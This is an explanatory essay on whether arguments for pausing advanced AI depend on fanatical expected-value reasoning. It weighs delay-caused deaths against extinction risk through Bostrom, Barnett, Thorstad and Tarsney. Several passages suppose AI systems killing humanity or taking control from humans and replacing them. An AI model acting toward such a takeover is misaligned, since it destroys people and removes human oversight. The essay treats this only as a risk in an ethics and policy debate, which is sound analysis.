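# Does the case for slowing AI depend on fanatical expected value reasoning?

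## What slowing AI could cost and what it could save

The case for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is that the most advanced systems might cause human extinction, so developers or governments should delay them. But if advanced AI would cure diseases or slow ageing, some people will die during the delay whom earlier AI would have saved. One well-known defence of accepting those deaths is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, which rests on the immense number of future lives that depend on humanity's survival. Critics call such reasoning fanatical, meaning roughly that it lets a tiny chance of an enormous good override a large and nearly certain loss.

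"Pausing AI" and "slowing AI" both mean any deliberate delay in building or deploying the most advanced AI, from weeks to decades. This covers quite different policies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) included slower AI progress in general, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Grace also complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. Four years later, slowing AI is the subject of bills in two national legislatures.

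### Who asks for a pause and who opposes one

In an early public call to slow AI, experts and business leaders signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that they wanted time to set up oversight and safety protocols.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the announcement. Such a delay may achieve little on its own because other research continues. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), gave a median estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which is probably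 a slight underestimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Lifland wants far more than that, with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and then an international deal, because getting the risk very low would take many years. US Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar demand in September in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are now promoting a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). UK lawmakers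 also have a bill against superintelligence, Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The most extreme proposal is the worldwide ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly wipe out humanity. The book's companion website includes a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which states would neither develop superintelligence nor permit work that materially advances toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out a similar plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs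 above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit that many near-frontier models of 2025 already exceeded. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Even a ban like this would be a pause, since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

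Opponents object to different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. But Amodei uses "pausing" to mean a full stop, and the same essay argues that developers need to slow down. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) contrasts Sanders's appeal with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's worry that an immediate halt could make an AI takeover more likely.

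Matthew Barnett (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He wants AI to arrive sooner because it could help billions of people. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a halt would interrupt this process for AI. The analogy is weakest for an accident that kills everyone, which is where the argument most needs it, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Barnett also thinks such an accident is very unlikely, however.

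### What a pause could save

No record of past extinctions can tell us how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so the debate relies on expert judgment, and experts disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates the results of a large survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Because the question also covers disempowerment, the risk of extinction alone should be somewhat lower.

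In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. The eight-point gap is not an estimate of what a pause would achieve, because the slow scenario describes a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a deliberate halt might carry other dangers.

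Judging a pause requires an estimate of its risk reduction, which is the net fall in the probability of human extinction that it causes, in percentage points. If a pause takes the risk from 10% to 9%, the risk reduction is one percentage point. The fall is net because a pause can raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that stops for some months and learns nothing from stopping. If computing power is fixed, the pause only lengthens the time that the laboratory spends with a dangerous system. If computing power is growing, the laboratory restarts with more of it and gets through the later stages faster, which can avoid more danger than the wait adds. In the example, the two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

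Competition could limit the benefit of slowing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Slowing AI would also prolong the world's exposure to dangers that AI might help to avert, such as engineered pandemics. With these effects included, nobody knows with any confidence whether the net benefit of many real proposals is large, small or negative.

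### Expected value, and whose lives count

To weigh an uncertain rescue against a more certain loss, many economists and philosophers use expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first saves 100 people for certain. The second has a 10% chance of saving 2,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is

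0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200 lives.

A ministry that maximises expected value picks the second programme, even though it has a 90% chance of saving no one. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 200 million people has the same expected value, 200 lives saved. Many people who are comfortable choosing the second programme are reluctant to take that gamble.

The result also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also considers those of everyone who might live later. Philosophers use "person-affecting" for a whole family of theories, but this simple version is enough here.

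The person-affecting and impersonal views differ vastly on how much would be lost in extinction. The world had around 8.2 billion people in 2025, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, updated since). On the person-affecting view, extinction therefore means 8.2 billion deaths, and reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. The impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation, which estimates put at many trillions of people or far more. Several of Bostrom's recent models use the person-affecting view, and their results often favour accepting a substantial risk in exchange for an earlier launch.

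### What a pause could cost

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, a figure that Bostrom sets against the dangers of superintelligence. That is about 62 million deaths a year, close to the 63 million that Ritchie and Mathieu give for 2025, drawing on United Nations data.

The deaths to count against delay are those that earlier advanced AI would have prevented. They would reach the full 62 million a year only if advanced AI ended death from every cause, and the true number is surely lower. AI might fail to defeat ageing, or defeat it only for those who can pay. The investor Geoff Ralston (2026) argues in *Stop!* that specialised models, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, can save lives without superintelligence. Barnett doubts that they would do much. He argues that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners,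 because the scanners needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He thinks only general-purpose AI could build the equivalent industries quickly, and a pause would delay that kind of AI.

Bostrom observes that AI systems just short of human-level generality would probably not cut mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then spread across the world. If that takes five years, a one-year pause would cause few additional deaths during that year. But the same five-year lag may follow whenever the AI arrives, in which case the pause would still delay every cure by a year and the additional deaths would come later. The lag reduces the total number of additional deaths only if trials, hospitals or ordinary medicine improve in the meantime.

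The risk from AI also lowers the expected number of deaths from delay. If advanced AI launched without a pause would have killed everyone, someone who dies of cancer during the pause loses nothing by it, because they would have died sooner without it. Everyone who survives the pause gains at least its full length in extra life. Delay therefore causes deaths only if the earlier launch would have gone well. If the chance of that is 90%, a year's delay causes at most 56 million expected deaths rather than 62 million.

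The ceiling is based on today's annual number of deaths. United Nations projections show that number rising over the coming decades, so somewhat more people would die during a long pause. The ceiling also leaves out other losses. Barnett counts the poverty that faster growth would relieve, and a person whom AI saved from ageing might gain centuries of life rather than years.

### Three example pauses

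Barnett would accept some pauses. Barnett considers a one-year delay "clearly worthwhile" if it cuts extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cuts it by one point. Barnett estimates nearly a billion deaths during the ten-year delay, though the current death rate gives a total of 620 million. These two cases, and a third with a far smaller effect on the risk, are useful points of comparison.

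| Example | Delay | Cost of delay, at most | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-year pause | 1 year | 62 million deaths | 10 percentage points |
| The ten-year pause | 10 years | 620 million deaths | 1 percentage point |
| The one-in-a-million pause | 10 years | 620 million deaths | 0.0001 percentage points (one in a million) |

The numbers are assumptions, not forecasts of what any actual law or treaty would do. The last two pauses have the same length and maximum cost. They differ only in risk reduction, which is 10,000 times smaller in the one-in-a-million pause. If a rule implies that one pause is right and the other wrong, the difference in risk reduction must be the reason.

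If we count only people now alive, the one-year pause saves many more lives in expectation than it could lose. Ten percentage points of 8.2 billion is 820 million lives, compared with up to 62 million deaths from the delay. The ten-year pause saves 82 million in expectation but could lose up to 620 million, and the one-in-a-million pause saves about 8,200. If the true number of deaths from delay is anywhere near its upper limit, supporters of the two longer pauses must appeal to something besides the number of present lives, most obviously future generations, though there may be other grounds. This leaves open which of these pauses can be defended only by letting a small probability of a vast future outweigh hundreds of millions of deaths.

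## The argument from the size of the future

A pause that costs more present lives than it saves could still be right if enough people come after us. Set out premise by premise, the argument is this:

1. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today, and their lives matter as much as ours.
2. Extinction would lose all of those lives.
3. A delay of a few years or decades would lose only a sliver of that future.
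4. Pausing AI would make extinction less likely.
5. We should choose the option with the highest expected value.

It follows that we should pause AI, even if earlier AI would have saved hundreds of millions of lives. Critics have disputed every premise, but the charge of fanaticism concerns the last one, that we should maximise expected value.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent reason to hurry. If people could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and each of its roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars could support 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> if human minds ran on computers. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that faster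 technology matters more than almost anything else.

Bostrom concludes the opposite, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay would lose only a few years of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically delay technology by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation, which is ten million years' worth. This is why Bostrom can say that such a reduction would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

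This comparison depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people are alive in each year, because a larger population raises the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so the one-in-a-million pause would save a hundred times as much of the future as it lost. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on the timing is too strong on these assumptions, since a ten-year pause that lowered the risk by one in a billion would lose ten times as much of the future as it saved.

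The conclusion also depends on the impersonal view. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if only existing people count, speed becomes a serious goal in its own right, because people now alive have to survive until the technology arrives. Bostrom (2026) works out in detail what follows if only existing people count, so its frequent preference for moving fast does not retract the older argument, which rests on the impersonal view.

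### How many lives are at stake

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom shows that the argument doesn't depend on space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length are possible. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. If future minds mostly run on computers across the accessible universe, the estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Even a 1% chance that this figure is right gives 10<sup>50</sup> lives in expectation, so almost any reduction in risk outweighs the lives of everyone on Earth.

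Bostrom derives from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either ends intelligent life that began on Earth too early or permanently destroys most of its potential. Bostrom intends the rule for people acting out of an impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and says it does not always hold.

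Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, which is a problem for the longest pauses. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and a ban on advanced AI that no later government could lift might turn into such a regime. The delay would then lose most of the future's potential rather than a small fraction of it. If stagnation is about as bad as extinction, as Bostrom suggests, a pause that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point but adds a one-point risk of lasting forever has no net benefit. The argument therefore supports only pauses that are very likely to end.

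### The break-even stake

How large does the future have to be for a particular pause to pay? Let *C* be the cost of delay in lives, *r* the risk reduction written as a fraction, and *V* the number of lives that humanity's survival is worth. The pause saves *r* × *V* lives in expectation and costs *C*, so it pays when

*r* × *V* > *C*, or in other words when *V* > *C* / *r*.

The quantity *C* / *r* is the break-even stake. For the ten-year pause it is 620 million divided by 0.01, or 62 billion lives.

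| Example | Cost of delay, at most | Risk reduction | Break-even stake | Compared with today's 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one-year pause | 62 million | 10 percentage points | 620 million lives | about one-thirteenth |
| The ten-year pause | 620 million | 1 percentage point | 62 billion lives | about 8 times |
| The one-in-a-million pause | 620 million | one in a million | 620 trillion lives | about 76,000 times |

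The one-year pause is worthwhile even if nobody is ever born again. The ten-year pause is worthwhile only if we count at least about 54 billion future people in addition to the 8.2 billion alive today. If the population stayed where it is and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born each year, and it would take a little over five centuries to reach that number. At the same birth rate, humanity would have to last for about six million years to justify the one-in-a-million pause, so only that pause requires its defenders to appeal to a vast future.

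These stakes assume that advanced AI would have prevented every death during the delay, and they fall in proportion if it would have prevented fewer. If it would have prevented only a tenth of them, the ten-year pause breaks even at 6.2 billion lives, less than the present population.

Supporters of a pause differ in how much weight they give the future. In the comments on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers existential risk by a percentage point. Michael Dickens replied that this holds "only if you don't care at all about people who aren't yet born." Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who favours a well-timed pause, would personally accept a year's delay for a cut in risk of 0.002 percentage points if deaths were the only downside. At up to 62 million deaths a year,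 that threshold implies valuing survival at about three trillion lives, nearly 400 times the present population.

This is a strong position, but it requires far more than Bostrom's "slightest effect". The one-in-a-million pause lowers the risk by only 0.00001 percentage points for each year of delay, which is 1/200 of the reduction Greenblatt requires. When Greenblatt also accounts for other dangers during a delay, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, the required reduction rises to 0.1 percentage points a year, which is exactly what the ten-year pause achieves. So someone can give great weight to future generations, support a long pause, and still reject the one-in-a-million pause.

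In the same discussion, Barnett questioned whether people who might never exist should have this weight. He argued that our choices decide whether future generations will exist, which makes their moral status much less clear than that of people already here. Anyone who agrees rejects the impersonal view, and with it the argument from the size of the future. But Barnett also has objections for those who accept that view.

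### Would AI successors make up the loss?

Barnett accepts the one-year pause and rejects the ten-year one. Both verdicts are right if survival is worth about 8.2 billion lives, because that number lies between the break-even stakes for the two pauses. He values survival no higher than that because he thinks extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems capable of killing everyone would presumably carry on, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps settle the galaxies we might have settled. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the people it killed, but other minds would still live out the long future.

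Bostrom's definitions give this objection some support. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, and he thinks our descendants could change beyond recognition without anything having gone wrong. But he writes that if another intelligent species evolved to replace us, it might lack the qualities we have reason to value. He also lists "flawed realization" as a form of existential catastrophe, in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irreparable form. A universe run by capable machines that feel nothing could fit that description.

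One of the main disputes is whether AI successors would be conscious. Barnett thinks it is confused to suppose that biological matter has some special power to produce moral value. He also holds that having complex, long-term goals in the world gives a being moral status, whether or not it feels pleasure or pain. Dylan Richardson replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that AI minds might be far stranger than this assumes. They might have experiences only in short bursts tied to single tasks, or they might amount to one enormous mind. Greenblatt objected that even if Barnett is right that satisfying an AI system's goals has some value, the possible AI-run worlds could differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

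Toby Tremlett pointed out that the objection has a gap whether or not AI systems are conscious. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, the machines would stop, and nothing would replace us. The objection applies only to extinction by an AI that can run the world alone, which is just part of the danger.

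Suppose that a surviving humanity would live the 10<sup>16</sup> lives of Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, and that AI successors would either make up the loss completely or contribute nothing. To reject the one-in-a-million pause, Barnett must then put the chance that they make it up above about 94%. That is a very confident view, but a person could hold it. To reject the ten-year pause, Barnett must put the chance above 99.999%, and nothing known about the minds of future AI systems could justify that.

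This calculation assumes that AI successors could at best equal us. They might also do better, and a defender of the pause has to count those cases. David Denkenberger argued in reply to Barnett that our future and theirs are extremely unlikely to be equally valuable, so the stakes stay enormous. That is true, but it supports delay only if we expect AI successors to do worse on average. Denkenberger says that the vast majority of people who argue about this expect them to do worse. Opinion is weak evidence on such a question, but Barnett has no better evidence that they would do just as well.

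### Can anyone predict effects that far away?

Barnett also denies that anyone can foresee what a policy will do over billions of years. He notes that housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years. He adds that nobody would support a ruinous war because of a calculation about benefits in the distant future. He sees no reason to rely on such calculations for AI if we ignore them everywhere else.

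A defender can reply that the argument requires very little prediction. The defender only has to claim that humanity will have no descendants in a million years if it dies out, and may have many if it survives. Extinction is unusual because it can't be reversed, whereas people can rebuild after a war and repeal a bad housing law. Some broad outcomes may be predictable even when the details are not. Charlie Guthmann suggested to Barnett that an observer five million years ago, told that humans were coming, could have guessed that they would become dominant and that chimpanzees would decline.

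The argument still depends on two nontrivial forecasts. The first is that the pause will lower the risk. Estimates range from almost no effect to halving the risk, but they concern the next few decades, which governments already have to plan for. The second is that the long future will be good on the whole. Bostrom assumes this because people commonly think present lives are worth living, and because a civilisation able to settle galaxies could surely provide at least minimal comfort. Guthmann objected that we do not know whether a humanity spread across space would do more good than harm. If a wonderful future and a terrible one were equally likely, the future's size would give us no reason to protect it.

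Barnett's stronger point is that the benefits of a pause may fade until the far future is much the same either way. If AI systems will eventually take control from humans, preventing a takeover now only extends human control for a time that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that this assumes an eventual takeover is certain. If the probability were 99%, or even 99.9999999%, the remaining chance of lasting human control would still make the stakes astronomical.

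With the 10<sup>23</sup> future lives that Barnett uses to describe Bostrom's argument, the last of those percentages leaves a one-in-a-billion chance, worth 100 trillion lives in expectation. That is more than enough to justify the ten-year pause but too little to justify the one-in-a-million pause. A defender who argues this way lets a minute probability decide the matter, which is unnecessary for the ten-year pause. A future that is "very short by astronomical standards" can still be long enough, because another five or six centuries of human survival at today's numbers would outweigh the delay. To defeat the case for the ten-year pause in this way, Barnett would have to show that humanity is likely to lose its place within a few hundred years whatever we do now.

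### Later risks and the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of the future on different grounds. Even if humanity survives this century, it must also survive each century after that to last a billion years. If the risk stays high, we should expect a short future.

In a simple model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, say 20%. If humanity survives this century, it gets that century, an 80% chance of a second, a 64% chance of a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … is 5, so survival now is worth five centuries of human life. The number of centuries is always 1 divided by the risk. At 10 billion lives a century, survival is worth 50 billion lives if the risk is 20%, and 10 trillion if it is 0.1%. But removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one century of human life, about 10 billion lives, in both cases. A higher risk leaves more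 to remove, and it also shortens the expected future by the same factor.

In this model, the one-year pause is worthwhile at any level of risk, because even a single century of human life is worth more than 620 million lives. The ten-year pause is worthwhile if the risk per century is below about 16%. That is close to Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, one of several estimates that Christian Tarsney (2026) collects in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. If Ord's figure held for every century to come, the ten-year pause's benefits and harms would almost exactly balance. Among the others, the astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003 for a 50% chance that humanity would not survive this century, and if every century were that dangerous, the ten-year pause would not be worthwhile. In a 2023 study, specialists in such risks gave a median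 of 6% for human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with good track records gave 1%. At either level, the ten-year pause is easily worthwhile. The one-in-a-million pause is worthwhile only if the risk is below about one in 62,000 per century, which is far lower than any of these estimates.

Defenders of the larger estimates reply that the risk will not stay the same. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, we live in an unusually dangerous period. If humanity survives it, gains wisdom and settles other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone, the risk may become very small and stay that way. Tarsney calls the hypothesis speculative but finds it intuitive, and thinks a probability below about 0.1% would be overconfident.

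A probability of 0.1% is enough to justify some pauses. Applied to Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth, it makes survival worth 10 trillion lives. That is over 100 times the break-even stake of the ten-year pause, but about one-sixtieth of what the one-in-a-million pause needs. To justify the one-in-a-million pause, a defender must either be much more confident in the time of perils or include the larger populations that depend on space settlement and digital minds. Those populations are also in doubt because, as Tarsney notes, even a civilisation that lasts may never grow as large as its resources allow.

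### Why uncertainty raises the stakes

Tarsney explains why such doubts tend to raise the expected size of the future. Suppose your best guess for the number of future people is 10<sup>16</sup>, but you think it equally likely that the true number is ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, five times your best guess. If you are less sure and split your confidence evenly between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup>, the average is half a million times your best guess. The average rises because the low number can fall below your best guess by at most the guess itself, while the high number can exceed it almost without limit. When uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude, the highest estimates account for nearly all of the expected value, even if they are improbable.

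A defender can use this against Thorstad without refuting him. Tarsney considers someone who gives a future as large as Bostrom's digital one a chance of only one in a billion billion, or 10<sup>−18</sup>. Multiplied by 10<sup>52</sup> lives, that leaves 10<sup>34</sup> lives in expectation. More evidence of high risks in later centuries would hardly help the critic. The one-in-a-million pause would remain worthwhile in expectation unless that evidence pushed the probability of the vast future below about 10<sup>−37</sup>, and nobody can claim that much certainty about the distant future.

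Tarsney accepts that this reply relies on following expected value reasoning even when the probabilities are tiny. The pause has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and survival then has a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of leading to the vast future, so the chance that the pause secures that future is 10<sup>−24</sup>. The expected gain is still 10<sup>28</sup> lives, against a loss of at most 620 million. On this reasoning, even someone almost certain that Thorstad is right would have to accept those deaths because of the small chance that he is wrong.

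## What counts as fanatical, and whether a pause is a long shot

Most people would find it fanatical to accept hundreds of millions of deaths for a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of a vast future, but few would say that of a government that delayed a technology for a year to remove a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Ordinary caution becomes fanaticism somewhere between these cases, and philosophers have tried to work out what changes.

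### Fanaticism and its rivals

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however small, a chance of some larger good at that probability is better. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes a choice between a hundred happy years for certain and a gamble that offers a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of an even better life and otherwise kills you at once. A fanatic has to say that some life would be good enough to make the gamble worth taking, but most people feel that no life could be.

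Someone can also be fanatical about losses. They would accept a certain and very bad outcome to avoid a tiny risk of a worse one, provided the worse one is bad enough. Supporters of a pause can describe it as a chance to gain a long future or as a way to avoid losing one.

Anti-fanaticism is the opposite view, that small enough probabilities must get only limited weight, whatever the stakes. Tarsney treats both views as claims about what rationality requires, which leaves room for a third view, permissivism. Permissivists think rationality requires neither attitude, so one person may take the gamble and another refuse it without either making a mistake. A permissivist may also allow people to have no settled preference between a safe option and a long shot. Tarsney recommends this last position to people who dislike fanaticism.

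Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is a fanatic, because a large enough prize can make up for any fall in the odds. But everybody else would make many of the same choices.

No single choice can make someone a fanatic, since the definition covers every probability at once. A minister who supports the one-in-a-million pause but would give almost no weight to any chance below one in a billion, whatever the stakes, is an anti-fanatic with a low threshold. So a critic who calls that pause fanatical must be objecting to the reasoning behind it, on the grounds that it would justify the same deaths for a chance of one in a trillion, or any smaller chance, if the future were large enough. We can test a defence of a pause by asking whether it still works when we give almost no weight to probabilities below some threshold, and how low that threshold would have to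 be.

### Muggers, insurance and future generations

Critics often conflate fanaticism with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, uses two cases to separate them. In the first, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both offer a tiny chance of an enormous good at almost no cost. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer, and suspects that many people feel the same.

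Snow in Los Angeles would be a freak event, but it fits what we believe about the weather, while the spell would overturn our whole understanding of the world. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore an outcome if it could happen only under theories we scarcely believe, but that we should still take account of rare events under theories we accept. A mugger could then no longer persuade us by promising a reward large enough to offset the implausibility of the promise.

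By this test, extinction from AI is not outlandish, because many people who build AI take it seriously. The largest estimates of the future are easier to dismiss. Kaczmarek's rule lets someone ignore a universe full of digital minds if they give it only a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance, but not if they give it a 1% chance. If they do ignore it, the defence of the one-in-a-million pause that relied on it fails.

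The journalist Dylan Matthews likened work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging in 2015, and complained that nobody could tell a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of success from a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance. This would be a serious problem if the chance were anywhere near that small. But not knowing whether AI is dangerous, or whether anyone can make it safer, does not justify a minute probability, because assigning one means being almost certain that the work will make no difference.

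Caring about large stakes at ordinary odds is not fanatical either. A family that insures its house pays a premium to protect itself against a fire that will probably never happen, but it would refuse if the premium were high enough or the fire unlikely enough. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore consistently buy the same insurance.

Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of our time, is a claim about what matters, while fanaticism is a claim about how to handle risk, and a person can hold either without the other. A longtermist could give almost no weight to chances below one in a thousand and still support the ten-year pause, which lowers the risk by one in a hundred. And someone who cares only about people now alive could be a fanatic, willing to give up a guaranteed cure for malaria for a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of giving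 everyone alive today a long enough happy life.

### Tiny chances and tiny differences

In all of these definitions, one option is certain and the other is a gamble with a tiny chance of success. Tarsney points out that real decisions about extinction rarely look like this, and uses two small payoff tables to show the difference. He writes the small probability as 2*ε* and the large prize as 1/*ε*. If 2*ε* is one in a million, the prize is worth 2,000,000 units, and the first choice is this:

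| | State 1 (999,999 in a million) | State 2 (1 in a million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

The long shot has the higher expected value, although it almost always pays nothing. In the second choice, the prize is about as likely as a coin landing heads, whichever option we take:

| | State 1 (49.99995%) | State 2 (50.00005%) | Expected value |
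|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 2,000,001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Long shot | 0 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,001 |

In the second choice, the safe option gives the prize in the first state, plus one unit in both states. The long shot gives the prize in the other state, which is very slightly more likely, without the extra unit. As in the first choice, the long shot raises the chance of the prize by one in a million and the expected value by one unit. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds expected value reasoning fanatical in the first choice will find it equally fanatical in the second.

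A pause belongs with the second table. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 15% without a pause, and that the one-year pause lowers it to 5%, the ten-year pause to 14%, and the one-in-a-million pause to 14.9999%. In every case, humanity will probably survive but could go extinct. Describing a pause as a desperate gamble on a remote hope of survival is therefore misleading, even when the pause changes the odds very little.

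A principle about choosing between sure things and gambles does not apply to a pause, because neither pausing nor going ahead has a certain outcome. The critic needs a broader form of anti-fanaticism that also gives only limited weight to small differences between middling probabilities.

Tarsney thinks we should care about how well the world goes, and about our own part in it only as a means to that. On this view, a pause isn't a long shot merely because it will almost certainly make no difference to whether we survive. He also doubts that such choices usually make no difference. If history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. This is easy to believe of a ten-year halt to AI, which would change who governs, which companies survive and perhaps which wars break out.

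The case for a pause is slightly stronger than the tables suggest, because going ahead with AI is not as safe as the safe option in Tarsney's framework. That option makes things a little better whatever happens, as a gift of cash to a poor family would, whereas going ahead with AI saves lives only if the launch goes well.

The first table could describe a pause only for an extreme pessimist, someone who was almost sure that AI would kill everyone and almost sure that a pause would not prevent it. For that person, a pause would be a bet on a remote chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the first belief, but they want a worldwide ban because they think it could work.

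### A government's choice and a campaigner's

The size of the difference depends on who is choosing. A coalition of governments that could impose the ten-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Governments often act on odds like that, for instance when they build defences against a flood with a one-in-a-hundred chance in any year. But a campaigner or donor who supports the same pause may raise the chance that governments adopt it by only one in a million. That person would then lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million.

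Voters are in the same position. Tarsney notes that a candidate is never certain to lose without your vote or to win with it. Suppose you have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election. Your vote is a long shot, but the electorate as a whole decides the result, and hardly anyone thinks it fanatical to vote for the sake of the millions of people the result affects.

The campaigner's gamble also differs from the government's in which losses are certain. A government that imposes the ten-year pause accepts up to 620 million deaths. A campaigner who raises the chance of that pause by one in a million raises the chance of those deaths by the same amount, so the expected harm and the expected benefit shrink by the same factor and the break-even stake doesn't change. The campaigner is certain to lose only the time or money spent, which could have gone to another cause.

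Such a long shot may be justified without appealing to a vast future. If we count only people now alive, the one-year pause saves 820 million lives in expectation and loses at most 62 million. A campaigner who raised its probability by one in a million would therefore save about 758 lives in expectation. In January 2025 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its cheapest programme saved a life for about $3,500. At that price, saving 758 lives would cost about $2.7 million.

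A rule that ignored every tiny difference in probability would give strange advice. Suppose a million campaigners could together bring about the one-year pause, each adding one in a million to its chance. If each of them decided that such a small contribution did not matter, none would act, and the pause would not happen even though all of them thought it clearly worthwhile. To avoid this, we can first judge the policy as a whole and then ask what each person should contribute.

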